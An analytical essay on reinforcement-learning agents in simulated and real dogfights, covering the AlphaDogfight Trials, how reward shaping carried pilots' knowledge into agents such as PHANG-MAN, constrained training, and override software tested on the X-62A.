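Falco's way of attacking is the best evidence that the agents learned something their makers had not taught them. Falco turned towards its opponent at once, fired head on and swerved away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

Pilots don't practise this because the training rules that shaped Banger's habits keep them at least 500 feet apart. The rules also limit the angle of a gun attack to 135 degrees, where zero is directly behind the target and 180 is nose to nose. They exist to prevent collisions, but the Center for Public Integrity also mentions a reason that would hold in war: a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage.

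Darcey told Overt Defense that nobody had programmed the attack. Heron's simple reward depended mainly on the angle and distance to the target. The agents first learned basic fighter maneuvers, and in time they all became so good at them that none could easily get a steady shot from behind, so fights began to end in draws. After that, agents that shot head on at the start and then tried to set up the same shot again rose to the top of the league, and Heron kept them.

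This account fits what self-play should do. Once every opponent can defend against the standard attack, agents are rewarded for finding a different one. Falco had also kept its older skills, since it got behind both Banger and Lockheed Martin's agent when they avoided the head-on pass.

Pilots already knew about head-on gun attacks before Falco used them, since there is a rule against them. League training showed that the attack works for an agent with extremely accurate aim in a simulator with no wreckage. Pilots had little reason to find this out, because few of them could aim well enough at that closing speed. Interviews with pilots would therefore probably have led Heron away from its winning tactic.

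The attack also depended on how much weight Heron's engineers gave survival when they set the goal that self-play learned to maximize. Bell told Sandboxx News that the agent gave equal weight to damaging its opponent and to avoiding risk, and that it would accept a head-on pass with a 51% chance of a kill. Suppose, for simplicity, that a kill is worth 1, being shot down is worth −1, staying away is worth 0 and every pass ends in a kill or a loss. A pass with a 51% chance of a kill then has an average value of 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02, slightly better than staying away. If being shot down counted ten times as much, the agent would need about a 91% chance of a kill to make the pass worthwhile. Bell said that Heron could make the agent more careful.

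Banger, at least, saw a use for a program that fights differently. He told Aviation Week that in combat against a single enemy he "would love to have it take that high-aspect gunshot", meaning a shot from in front of the enemy.

### Self-play after the trials

ACE's managers made a similar claim about the agents that flew the X-62A. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who then ran the programme, says that the agents learned from "billions" of simulations, though he too may have been counting decisions. The developers did not give them hundreds of pilots' reports on past engagements. In simulation, these agents consistently beat human pilots. But the early simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, so the agents could not learn from them to avoid it, and the developers had to add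 those rules before the agents could fly a real jet.

Other groups have since flown agents that learned in simulation. Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reports that such agents are flying a Gripen E, a Swedish fighter, in trials of combat beyond visual range. Tang and colleagues moved their policies from the simulator to real drones without further training, and the drones still used two tactics that nobody had scripted. In one, the evader dashed to the side of the arena, reversed and got behind the pursuer before the pursuer could turn. In the other, the evader darted left and right until the pursuer lost sight of it. The drones got their positions from an external motion-capture system, which removed much of the difficulty of seeing an opponent.

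The clearest recent figures for dogfights between fighter jets come from Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an F-16 agent in JSBSim, which the trials had also used, first by self-play and then against a mixture of opponents with different aims. The later version won 64% of 1,000 fights against the earlier one, lost 15% and drew the rest, a gap of about 186 Elo points if a draw counts as half a win. Some of the improvement may have come simply from extra training, since the later version trained for up to 30 hours longer.

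Selmonaj and colleagues then trained a "commander" program that told each aircraft in a team when to attack, when to manoeuvre for position and when to defend. Its teams won 83% of their ten-against-ten battles. Their opponents had the same flying skills but chose among them at random, so the win rate mainly reflects the benefit of choosing well and does not indicate how the teams would do against pilots.

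A single network that had to learn the flying and the tactics together, against the same kind of opponents, won none of these battles and lost 94% of them. It also lacked the curriculum, the varied league and the commander, so the experiment doesn't show which of them it needed most. But the result counts against the view that practice is enough. Selmonaj and colleagues used "domain knowledge" to divide the dogfight into three jobs, and the successful agents depended on that division. They also rewarded the attacking agent ten times as much for a kill from directly behind as for one from head on, which reflected how pilots are used to fighting.

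## The view that human expertise entered through the reward

Five years before those experiments, Lockheed Martin's engineers had also written pilots' preferences into a reward. Their agent, PHANG-MAN (Policy Hierarchy for Adaptive Novel Generation of Maneuvers), came second in the trials and is much better documented than the winner. TacAir-Soar's developers had interviewed pilots and written down rules, whereas PHANG-MAN's developers turned pilots' advice into numbers for the agent to maximise. If other teams did something similar, human expertise was still present in the trials, but in a form harder to recognise than a rule.

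### Three policies and a selector

Pope and colleagues trained three policies, each able to fly a whole fight. The control zone policy tries to get behind the opponent and stay there. The aggressive shooter goes for the close shots that do the most damage, even when they leave it open to a counter-attack. The conservative shooter gets the same reward for a distant hit as for a close one, so it tends to hold any position from which it can keep scoring.

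A fourth network, the selector, picks which of the three policies flies the aircraft ten times a second. The chosen policy moves the controls five times before the selector picks again. The engineers trained the three policies first, for up to a month, and then froze them so that they wouldn't change while the selector learned to use them. Training the selector took up to a week.

All four networks learned by soft actor-critic, the algorithm that Heron tried and dropped. It trains an actor, which is the policy itself, alongside a critic, which estimates the return from each action. The critic corrects its estimates using the rewards the agent receives, and the actor shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly. "Soft" refers to a bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied. If a hard left turn and a hard right turn look equally good, the agent gets more reward by using both than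 by settling on one, so it keeps experimenting. The algorithm also reuses old experience, which helps when a simulator is slow to run.

The selector did at least as well against every opponent as the best single policy, and often much better. The aggressive shooter was stronger when a fight began head on, and the control zone policy when neither side had an advantage. The selector learned when to switch among three styles that people had chosen.

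### The reward, term by term

PHANG-MAN's rewards depend mainly on two angles. The pointing angle is zero when the agent's nose points straight at the opponent. The tail angle is zero when the agent is directly behind the opponent and 180 degrees when directly in front. The formulas use these angles divided by 180, written *θ* for pointing and *φ* for the tail, so each ranges from 0 to 1.

They also use a gradual switch, S(*x*, *a*, *m*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*x* − *m*))), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* passes *m*. A larger *a* makes the switch more abrupt. In the table, *d* is the distance in feet, *v* the closing speed in feet per second, *h* the height in feet and *b* the size of the reward for a hit.

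| Term | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing angle | −*θ*^λ | A penalty at every decision unless the nose is on the opponent |
| Relative position | (*θ* − 2) · S(*φ*, 18, ½) − *θ* + 1 | About 1 for aiming from directly behind, about −1 for being in front |
| Closure | (*v* / 500) · [1 − S(*φ*, 18, ½)] · S(*d*, 1/500, 2900) | A reward for approaching from behind, which fades as the gap shrinks |
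| Hits given | *b* × range factor, with the opponent within 1° of the nose | Nearly the full amount from about 1,100 to 2,800 feet |
| Hits taken | −*b* × range factor, with the agent within 2° of the opponent's nose | Nearly the full penalty from about 500 to 3,500 feet |
| Altitude | −4 · [1 − S(*h*, 1/20, 1300)] | Almost no penalty at 1,400 feet, almost −4 at 1,200 |

The control zone policy used every term except the pointing angle, and it also had a penalty for getting too close from behind. The two shooters and the selector used only the pointing angle, the hits and the altitude. The printed formulas for hits taken and for getting too close seem to contain sign errors, but Pope and colleagues describe both as penalties.

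The relative position term expresses a preference about tactics. For an agent directly in front of its opponent, *φ* is 1 and the switch is almost 1, so the pointing angle *θ* cancels out and the term becomes (*θ* − 2) − *θ* + 1 = −1. An agent that meets its opponent nose to nose with its gun on target therefore scores the same −1 as an agent with an enemy on its tail. It can still earn 3 for a hit, but its position is penalized. This preference was not in the simulator's damage rules, under which a hit from in front did as much damage as a hit from behind at the same distance.

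The shooters' rewards ignored the tail angle, and these policies learned to attack from every side, including head on. The rewards also gave extra weight to small aiming errors, because λ was 4/9. At 1.8 degrees off target, *θ* is 0.01 and the penalty is about 0.13. With λ at 1, as in the selector's reward, the penalty would be 0.01, and correcting the last degree or two would hardly matter.

Such guidance mattered because PHANG-MAN's policies gave little weight to distant rewards. Each policy discounted future rewards by 1% per decision, so at 50 decisions a second, a reward ten seconds away counted for less than 1% of its value (0.99^500 ≈ 0.007). Working round behind an opponent can easily take ten seconds, so a reward for hits alone would have done little to encourage it.

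### What the pilots contributed

The idea of the control zone came from pilots, and their insights helped shape the control zone reward as a whole, though it is unclear who chose each number. Pope and colleagues, citing a Navy training manual, describe the zone as a rough cone behind an aircraft, 20 degrees wide at 2,000 feet and 40 degrees wide at 4,000.

Experts, including a former pilot, also watched playbacks of the three policies. The engineers adjusted the rewards in response and repeated the process until they settled on the final formulas. This process elicited expertise from people, as the interviews for TacAir-Soar did. Pope and colleagues likewise call reward shaping "a mechanism to incorporate expert pilot knowledge".

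Human expertise is harder to trace in a reward than in a rule. TacAir-Soar's developers could follow a link from a rule to the interview behind it, but nobody reading the number 18 in the position formula could tell whether it came from a pilot's remark or an engineer's experiment.

### When extra rewards change the goal

Extra rewards might help the agent learn without changing its goal, or they might change the goal itself. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives a condition that separates the two cases.

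Reward shaping had already produced a well-known failure, which Klassen (2016) recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem. Randløv and Alstrøm were training an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. In Klassen's simplified version, the agent loses 1 point for every step and earns 100 for reaching the goal, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward then earns 2 points and a step back loses 1. An agent that goes back and forth gains 1 point each time and, with enough time, collects more than the goal is worth.

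The cure is to give every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and to make the extra reward for moving from *s* to *s′* equal to

F = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount factor, 0.99 for PHANG-MAN. The potential works like height on a hill. Climbing earns a reward, descending costs the same amount, and a walk that returns to its starting point gains nothing.

Adding up the extra rewards over a fight shows why this is harmless. With the usual discounting, a fight that passes through states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on up to *s*_T earns

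[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀)

because each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the designers set the potential to zero for a finished fight, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. That depends on where the fight started and on nothing the agent did. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best.

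PHANG-MAN's penalty on the pointing angle is direct shaping, not potential-based shaping. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* explains that direct shaping rewards the current value of a measure, while potential-based shaping rewards an improvement in it. Suppose the agent breaks off an attack for five seconds to avoid being hit, with its nose 90 degrees away from the opponent, and then turns back. With a potential of −*θ*, and ignoring discounting, it loses 0.5 when it turns away and regains 0.5 when it turns back. Under the selector's standing penalty, it loses 0.5 at each of 50 decisions, or 25 in all, which is as much as the selector receives for half a second of perfect aim. The simulator had no penalty for looking away, so here the designers' view of good flying changed the goal.

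No potential function could reproduce the standing penalty. When an aircraft flies a loop that returns the fight to an earlier state, the potential-based rewards over that loop add up to zero, but the standing penalties add up to a loss.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of extra reward may lead to a worse policy, unless one assumes more about the task. However, a standing penalty can happen to leave the best policy unchanged. The theorem is about the best possible policy, which training on a problem this large is unlikely to find. Even a potential, which leaves the best policy unchanged, can affect which good policy an agent reaches in the time available. A distorting penalty can still be useful if the agent would otherwise learn nothing.

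### The shots PHANG-MAN stopped taking

PHANG-MAN's habit of breaking off attacks inside 800 feet, which helped it lose the final 16–4, is a plausible case of such a distortion. Pope and colleagues suspect two features of its training. They gave the aircraft ten times the normal health while the shooters trained, so that fights would last longer and provide more experience of hitting and being hit. An agent used to long fights may learn to prepare for the next pass even when the first will decide the match. They also left the opponent's health out of the agent's observations, so PHANG-MAN could not tell when one more hit would win. The team writes that they inadvertently trained the agent to give away "near victories".

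The reward formulas may be another cause. In the simulator, a second of good aim did 0.72 damage from 1,200 feet and 0.88 from 800. But the selector's reward was about 4.9 for a hit from 1,200 feet and about 0.09 for a hit from 800, while the penalty for being hit at 800 feet was still the full 5. An agent trained on this reward should turn away from a nose-to-nose encounter at 800 feet, as PHANG-MAN seemed to do.

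Somebody at Lockheed Martin decided that hits from closer than about 1,000 feet should hardly count. The choice resembles the caution of pilots who practise with at least 500 feet between aircraft, though it may have been an engineer's own margin against overshooting. Either way, a human judgement about sensible distances probably helped Lockheed Martin's opponent win the final.

### Thirteen versions

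Pope and colleagues report tests of 13 versions of PHANG-MAN. Each version fought 100 times against each of three opponents: the first version, the conservative shooter alone and the aggressive shooter alone. The table gives wins minus losses for the most informative versions.

| Version | Selector's reward | First version | Conservative shooter | Aggressive shooter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
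| 1 | Hits, altitude, tail angle | 40 | 7 | 5 | 52 |
| 9b | Hits, altitude, pointing angle | 49 | 36 | 49 | 134 |
| 10 | Hits only | 43 | 12 | 36 | 91 |
| 11a | Hits, altitude, pointing angle | 46 | 36 | 37 | 119 |
| 11b | Hits, altitude, pointing angle | 47 | 43 | 36 | 126 |

The team entered version 9b in the final because it had the highest total. The improvement from 52 to 134 shows that the engineers' changes helped, but they changed many things at once. Between versions 6 and 7, for example, they replaced the tail-angle penalty with a pointing-angle penalty and gave the selector a third policy. The total rose from 95 to 111, but it is impossible to tell how much each change contributed.

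Version 10 comes closest to a test of the shaping. Its selector was rewarded and penalized only for hits, and it scored 28 and 35 points less than the next two versions, 11a and 11b. Nearly all of the difference came from one opponent, the conservative shooter. Version 10 lost a few more of those fights than the later versions did (26, against 23 and 18), but it drew 36, about twice as many as either. The later selectors received a small, constant penalty for pointing away from the opponent, which may have taught them to press an attack until it succeeded.

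The comparison is not clean, though, because versions 11a and 11b also practised more often from starting positions like those in the trials, and the test used similar positions. They had both the pointing penalty and the altitude penalty, so either could have made the difference. Chance also affects the scores. Versions 9a and 9b differed only in one day of training for the selector or its team, yet they scored 116 and 134. If the fights are treated as independent, two equally good agents would differ by about 15 points on average over 300 fights.

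Even a clean comparison would have tested only part of the human contribution, because no version of PHANG-MAN learned from the simulator's score alone. Version 10's selector chose among the same three policies as the selectors in 11a and 11b, and one of those policies had learned from the reward that pilots helped to design. The version 10 selector's own reward for hits also included the 1,000-foot cut-off.

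### The reply from Heron's win

Those who doubt that human advice mattered can answer that PHANG-MAN, the most heavily documented case of it, came second to Heron's agent, which its engineers say learned by reinforcement learning alone. DeMay and colleagues warn that shaping limits what an agent can discover and often encourages behaviour its designers never intended. PHANG-MAN's reluctance to shoot at close range fits both warnings.

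But Heron also shaped its rewards. Darcey told Overt Defense that the company used the angle and distance to the target, plus "some other things built off of that". Heron has published little more about the rewards. Without the formulas, the weights or any tests with a reward term removed, nobody outside the company can say how much the rewards contributed.

From what Darcey did say, Heron's reward sounds rather like the one for PHANG-MAN's shooters, which also depended on pointing and distance and ignored the tail angle. The shooters learned to attack head on too. So although nobody programmed Falco's usual attack, Heron seems to have chosen a reward that allowed it. If the reward had included a position term like the one in the control zone reward, the same league might have produced an agent that kept trying to get behind its opponents.

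Heron's better defence is that its league made agents trained on different rewards compete. An agent whose reward taught it bad tactics would have lost and been eliminated. People proposed the rewards, but scores in the simulator determined which ones were kept. Lockheed Martin's engineers also selected by results, but they had a former pilot's opinion of the flying as well, and a pilot might mark down a winning tactic because it looks reckless.

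Darcey also said Heron had two virtual-reality cockpits for things "like helping training these agents". This suggests that people flew with or against the agents at some stage, though he did not explain how.

Engineers still shape rewards in much the same way. The reward in *DRG-MAPPO* (2026), a method for training teams of aircraft, includes (1 − *θ*) · e^(−*d*/*D*), where *D* is the maximum range of an engagement. This term is largest when the nose points at a nearby enemy, and the agent receives it at every step, so it is not potential-based either. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) combines a similar reward with 1,000 points for a victory. It argues that rewarding only the result often makes training slow and unstable. But it also cites a group that trained agents for combat beyond visual range by rewarding only kills, so shaping,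 though common, may not be necessary.

A strategy game offers stronger evidence that an agent can learn without a shaped reward. The agent in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* was rewarded only for the result, and after seven days of training it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Because a beginner that moves at random almost never finds the enemy's base, the designers placed the two bases a few squares apart at first and moved them further apart as the agent improved. *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise replaced shaping with gradually harder exercises, after finding that agents with only a sparse reward explored very inefficiently. In both projects, people still helped the agent learn by choosing its exercises, but they did not change its goal.

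### Temporary and permanent advice

Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) came closest to testing this view directly in air combat, in *Homotopy Based Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy for Autonomous Air Combat*. They trained three agents with soft actor-critic in a simplified simulator. The first received only a score, which rewarded winning and penalised losing, overloading the aircraft or taking too long. The second also received penalties for bad angles and distances throughout training. The third started with the same penalties, but they were gradually reduced to zero, so it finished training with only the score.

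In the easier of two tasks, the opponent flew straight and level. The table shows how often each agent won from four starting positions.

| Start | Score only | Permanent penalties | Fading penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral | 100% | 3.7% | 100% |
| Head on | 73.3% | 7.4% | 99.9% |
| Disadvantage | 6.6% | 0% | 98.4% |

The permanent penalties did great harm. An agent trained with them won almost only when it started behind its opponent, where the angles were already good. The fading penalties helped greatly, especially from a bad start, which the agent trained on the score alone had hardly learned to escape.

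The results changed when the agents learned by self-play and then fought one another. Among fights that had a winner, the agent with fading penalties beat the score-only agent in 67% to 81% and the agent with permanent penalties in about 61%. The agent with permanent penalties beat the score-only agent in 58% to 61%, although Zhu and colleagues conclude that permanent penalties are unsuited to such fights.

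On this evidence, human advice is most useful early in training and does less harm if the designers then withdraw it. This partly supports each side, because the best agent ended up maximising only the score but would probably not have become so good without the advice. However, the simulator was far simpler than the one in the trials. It treated each aircraft as a point moving at full throttle, and an agent won by getting roughly behind its opponent, with up to 60 degrees of error allowed. This score already favours the pilots' idea of a good position. The results also seem to come from a single training run for each method, and when one agent fought an exact copy of itself, one side won 70% of the decided fights, so small differences in the results mean little.

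### Other places where people's knowledge entered

Even an agent with no shaped reward would have relied on many human decisions. In the trials, these included:

- **The simulator.** Engineers modelled the F-16 and decided what an agent could observe. Pope and colleagues also calculated useful quantities for their networks, such as the direction of the opponent, that a network would otherwise have had to work out.
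- **The score.** The organisers chose the shape of the weapons engagement zone, the damage formula and the hard deck.
- **The controls.** Heron chose a slow rate of control for smoothness and worked on handling before tactics. Darcey compared this to basketball, where knowing how to drive to the basket is no use without the body control to do it.
- **The scripted opponents.** DeMay and colleagues based the rules for some of their simpler agents on basic fighter maneuvers, and gave the teams these agents to train against. PHANG-MAN trained against 30 opponents besides itself, some of which its engineers had built to imitate rival teams.
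- **The curriculum.** Designers chose where fights began. PHANG-MAN's shooters always started with one aircraft in the other's weapons engagement zone, and a quarter of all its policies' practice fights were biased towards low altitude.
- **The final choice.** Lockheed Martin picked one agent out of 13, and did so partly by its results against opponents that resembled its rivals' earlier entries.

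Scripted opponents and starting positions matter more to the argument than the simulator and the score. People who believe in learning without teachers accept those two, because an agent has to get its goal from somewhere. An agent that practises against basic fighter maneuvers has to learn to beat them, and it may also learn a good deal about how pilots fly. AlphaMav0, which DeMay and colleagues trained by self-play with a curriculum, is the strongest case on the other side, but they do not describe the curriculum's exercises in enough detail to show how much human expertise those exercises supplied.

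### An experiment that would settle it

A proper test would train groups of agents that differ only in their rewards. The first group would receive only the simulator's score, with a curriculum to get it started. The second would also receive PHANG-MAN's standing rewards for angle and position. The third would receive those rewards in a potential-based form, which leaves the best policy unchanged, and the fourth would receive the standing rewards only at the beginning of training. All would have the same network, practice opponents, starting positions and amount of simulated flight. Each group would need at least five separately trained agents, because a single run can turn out unusually well or badly.

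The agents would then fight pilots and programs that none of them had met in training, and would be judged only by the simulator's score. If the score-only agents eventually did as well as the others, pilots' advice would have saved time without being necessary. If they still did worse however long they trained, the advice would have supplied something that practice did not. The experimenters should also record how the agents fight. If two groups won equally often but one shot head on and the other from behind, that would show that the designers' preferences still affected how the agents flew.

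A company or a large laboratory could afford such a test. JSBSim is free, and each of PHANG-MAN's policies took up to a month to train on a rented machine with eight graphics processors. Twenty such agents would take at most 20 machine-months, plus any time spent training a selector. Heron may already have part of the answer, since comparing the win rates of its 102 league agents with the reward each one received would show which kinds of advice had helped.

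## The view that restraint can be written as limits: training rules and the X-62A flights

PHANG-MAN learned to turn away from an easy shot at 800 feet, probably because somebody had decided that hits from that close should hardly count. On this view, if designers can make an agent hold back by accident, they should also be able to do it on purpose. They would write what the agent must not do as a limit, then either train the agent to stay within it or build something that stops the agent from crossing it. Pilots learn some of their caution from written rules for practice fights. In 2023 the Air Force flew agents in a real jet under such rules and reported no violations.

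### The rules the contest left out

The AlphaDogfight Trials left out two of these rules, the 500-foot minimum distance and the 135-degree limit on gun angles. Javorsek told Aviation Week that both aircraft in the final "were violating routinely" these limits, so Banger broke them despite his habit of following them.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022) sets a minimum distance between aircraft of 500 feet in an ordinary fight, and 1,000 feet at night, in bad weather or against a bomber or tanker. Its limit on gun angles applies within 9,000 feet, three times the range of the gun in the trials, so every nose-to-nose hit that Falco scored would have broken it. Two jets approaching each other at 500 miles an hour each take about six seconds to close from 9,000 feet to 500, which gives both pilots time to turn away. The manual allows unrestricted manoeuvring only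 above 5,000 feet over the ground, while the hard deck in the trials was at 1,000.

Most of these rules depend on a few numbers that an aircraft's instruments can supply many times a second. A few also require the attacker to recognise what the other aircraft is doing. An attacker must break off a practice attack if the target begins a low-level attack on the ground, or if the target is a helicopter that is refuelling in the air. The manual is mandatory, but it "does not preclude sound aircrew judgement" in situations that it does not clearly define.

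The trials did include one limit, the hard deck, and Heron's agents learned to respect it after often flying into it in earlier rounds.

### Putting a price on a breach

To train an agent to respect a limit, designers can give it a cost as well as a reward. The reward measures how well it fights, and the cost counts its breaches. This is called constrained reinforcement learning, and it looks for the policy that will

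maximise E[reward], subject to E[cost] ≤ *d*

where E means the average over many fights and *d* is the allowance. If every pass inside 500 feet costs 1 and *d* is 0.02, the agent may average one such pass in 50 fights.

Trial-and-error learning maximizes a single number, so designers usually combine reward and cost into reward − *w* × cost, where *w* is the penalty weight. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth 0, and a close pass, which breaks the rule, adds 0.1 to the agent's chance of winning. If the penalty for a close pass is 0.05, the agent still gains 0.05 on average, so training teaches it to break the rule. If the penalty is 0.2, the agent loses 0.1 on average and learns to keep its distance.

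Designers can start with a low weight and have the computer find the right value by raising *w* whenever the average cost is above *d* and lowering it whenever the cost is below. In the example, *w* would climb to about 0.1, where close passes stop being worthwhile.

However, some close passes help more than others. One that rescues a nearly lost fight might add 0.5 to the chance of winning, and an agent with a penalty of 0.2 would still make it. The agent would follow the rule in most fights and break it in the ones where breaking it helped most. A penalty above 1 would prevent this, because no pass can add more than 1 to the chance of winning. The hard deck was nearly as strict, since an aircraft that sank below it lost the fight.

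Very heavy penalties also have drawbacks. An agent that runs into its opponent early in training may learn to stay away before it has learned to fight. And if only one side follows the rule, the other can exploit that, as Falco did against Banger. Self-play could avoid this second problem by penalising both aircraft for the same breaches.

The allowance also limits only the average rate of breaches, which practice fights can only estimate. Even if an agent completes 1,000 practice fights without a breach, its true rate could be as high as about 3 in 1,000. That rate might be acceptable in a video game, but a breach between two real jets can kill people.

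Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Air Force Test Pilot School, described the aim of the flight tests in similar terms. Asked about trust in the agents, he says in Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* that the question is whether an agent can "achieve the objectives of the dogfighting set while complying with those norms". Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that training rewarded the agents for doing the right thing and corrected them for doing the wrong thing. This suggests that training used penalties, but the developers have not published a formula.

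### Overriding the agent

The other route leaves the agent as it is and adds a separate safeguard that can overrule it. The F-16 already has one for human pilots. If the software predicts that the jet is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a gentler version called Guardrails, which takes control away gradually. It works like this:

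1. The software predicts where the jet would go if it began a backup manoeuvre now, usually a level turn through 180 degrees.
2. It finds the smallest margin, *m*, between that predicted path and any of the limits.
3. It calculates its own share of control as e^(−*βm*), where *β* sets how early it steps in. The share is close to 0 when the margin is large and reaches 1 when the margin is gone.
4. It mixes the pilot's command with the backup command in those proportions.

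Suppose *β* is 1, the pilot is rolling towards forbidden airspace at 60 degrees a second, and the backup manoeuvre is a roll of 20 degrees a second the other way. With a margin of 3, the software's share is 5% and the jet rolls at about 56 degrees a second, so the pilot hardly notices. With a margin of 1, the share is 37% and the roll slows to about 31 degrees a second. With no margin left, the jet rolls away at 20 degrees a second, whatever the pilot does with the stick.

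Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62A in September 2024, in five flights with 14 test points. A human pilot flew the jet and tried to break the limits: a floor at 18,700 feet, a ceiling at 22,700 feet, a boundary on the map and a range of 0.2 to 4 g. In one test the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the boundary, but the software kept the jet flying alongside it. The altitude limits and the boundary held every time. The g-limit did not quite hold, because the jet overshot the software's commands by fractions of a g. The jet also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits when the pilot kept pushing against them.

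The overshoots show that the mathematical guarantee does not fully cover the real jet. It applies to a simplified aircraft, a single point flying without wind, and the real jet responded less neatly. Singletary and colleagues also left collision avoidance between aircraft, the limit that matters most in a dogfight, to future work. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested it in a simulation of the X-62A, where similar software steered a controller trained by reinforcement learning away from another aircraft. But that controller's only task was to fly straight and level, whereas a fighting agent would keep turning back towards the other jet.

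An override is attractive because engineers can check it without understanding the agent. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a planned flight test in which a neural network rejoins a formation, with override software and a human safety pilot standing by. The plan includes testing the override with a scripted controller in place of the network. Nobody can test a network in every situation it might encounter. In Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*, Valpiani said there was not yet a way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

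A safety pilot can handle situations that the software's designers did not foresee, but needs time to react. Two jets that are 2,000 feet apart and closing at 1,200 miles an hour will meet in 1.1 seconds.

### The first dogfights in the air

Officials reported that distance and speed for the closest approach in the X-62A's dogfights in September 2023. The agents began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finished with nose-to-nose encounters against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. Two pilots sat in the X-62A and could disengage the agent. They never had to during the dogfights, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024).

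According to Aerospace America, the agents came from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and, for comparison, the Applied Physics Laboratory. Shield AI had bought Heron Systems in 2021, though it is unclear how much of Falco remained in its agent. The developers often changed the software overnight and loaded it while the jet was taxiing or already in the air. Over 21 test flights, they changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

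The main evidence that restraint can be written as limits comes from Valpiani. In The Debrief's *DARPA’s Groundbreaking “ACE” Program and X-62A Becomes First AI-Controlled Jet to Dogfight*, he says there were "no violations of the training rules" in the test campaign. If the testers applied the manual in full, the agents could not use the head-on gun attack that had won the 2020 final. A written rule would then have been enough to exclude a tactic that competitive training had produced.

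Restraint usually makes an agent win less often, but officials classified the win-loss record for what they called "national security reasons", so outsiders can't tell how many more fights the agents would have won without the limits. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes Frank Kendall, the Secretary of the Air Force, as saying in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". But he may have meant the simulations, where agents were already beating pilots consistently.

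Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the jets in the X-62A flights flew at Mach 2, twice the speed of sound, while the official account gives 1,200 miles an hour. That is about Mach 1.6 at sea level and 1.8 at high altitude, so the magazine may have rounded it up. More importantly, 1,200 miles an hour was probably the speed at which the two jets closed on each other, with each flying at about 600. An aircraft flying at 1,200 would need a radius of about two miles for a level 9 g turn, compared with half a mile at 600.

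The magazine also writes that the 21 flights came before the dogfights. The Defense Department dates the flights from December 2022 to September 2023, the month of the dogfights, and Kohler gives 21 as the total after describing the dogfights, so the official figure most likely includes the dogfights. It may also include many flights without a real opponent. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, counts 12 AI flights on the X-62A in December 2022, all against simulated adversaries, though it shared these between ACE and a programme of its own. If all 12 are among the 21, only nine took place in 2023.

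A clean record over so few flights is encouraging but weak evidence. An agent that broke a rule on 13% of its flights would still have about a 5% chance of completing 21 without a breach, and one that broke a rule on 28% would have about the same chance of completing nine. Each flight contained several fights, which makes the evidence somewhat stronger, but the developers kept changing the agents, so no single version has a long record.

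The closest reported approach was also four times the 500-foot minimum. Either the agents kept well clear of the limit, or the testers had set a wider one for safety. If the testers did, the flights provide little evidence of how an agent behaves at 500 feet, where it would have the most incentive to break the rule.

It is also unclear how much of the restraint the agents had learned. The Defense Department described new methods "to train and test AI agent compliance", which sounds like constrained training. But Valpiani also credited the X-62A's "unique safety features", and Breaking Defense reports that the team encoded safety algorithms for the agent. The record would be equally clean whether an agent never tried to come too close or tried every time and was overruled. The Air Force has not released the number of times the software overrode the agent, which would distinguish the two cases.

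### Flights since 2023

Officials have published little about limits in later flights, including Kendall's ride in May 2024. In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that an agent had flown the X-62A through manoeuvres to evade missiles, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI*.

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) listed what the X-62A's flights still lacked, including real sensors and opponents that do not cooperate. An agent cannot follow a rule about distance if it does not know where the other aircraft is. The intercepts of April 2026 addressed the lack of real sensors. According to Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, the agents used data from a real infrared sensor to intercept a T-38, a two-seat training jet.

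An infrared sensor finds a target's direction much more easily than its distance, so a 500-foot limit would be harder to enforce from infrared data alone. The next upgrade will give the X-62A a radar, which measures distance directly.

According to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, a second set of flights that month tested "enhanced safety rules" that stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits its users have set. Kohler gives no results, but the Air Force was evidently still developing overrides nearly three years after the first dogfights.

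The converted F-16 that DARPA announced in July 2026 is one of a group modified under the VENOM programme, using a kit that leaves the jet's core software unchanged. The Air Force therefore no longer depends on a single experimental aircraft, so it can collect far more evidence about how agents behave.

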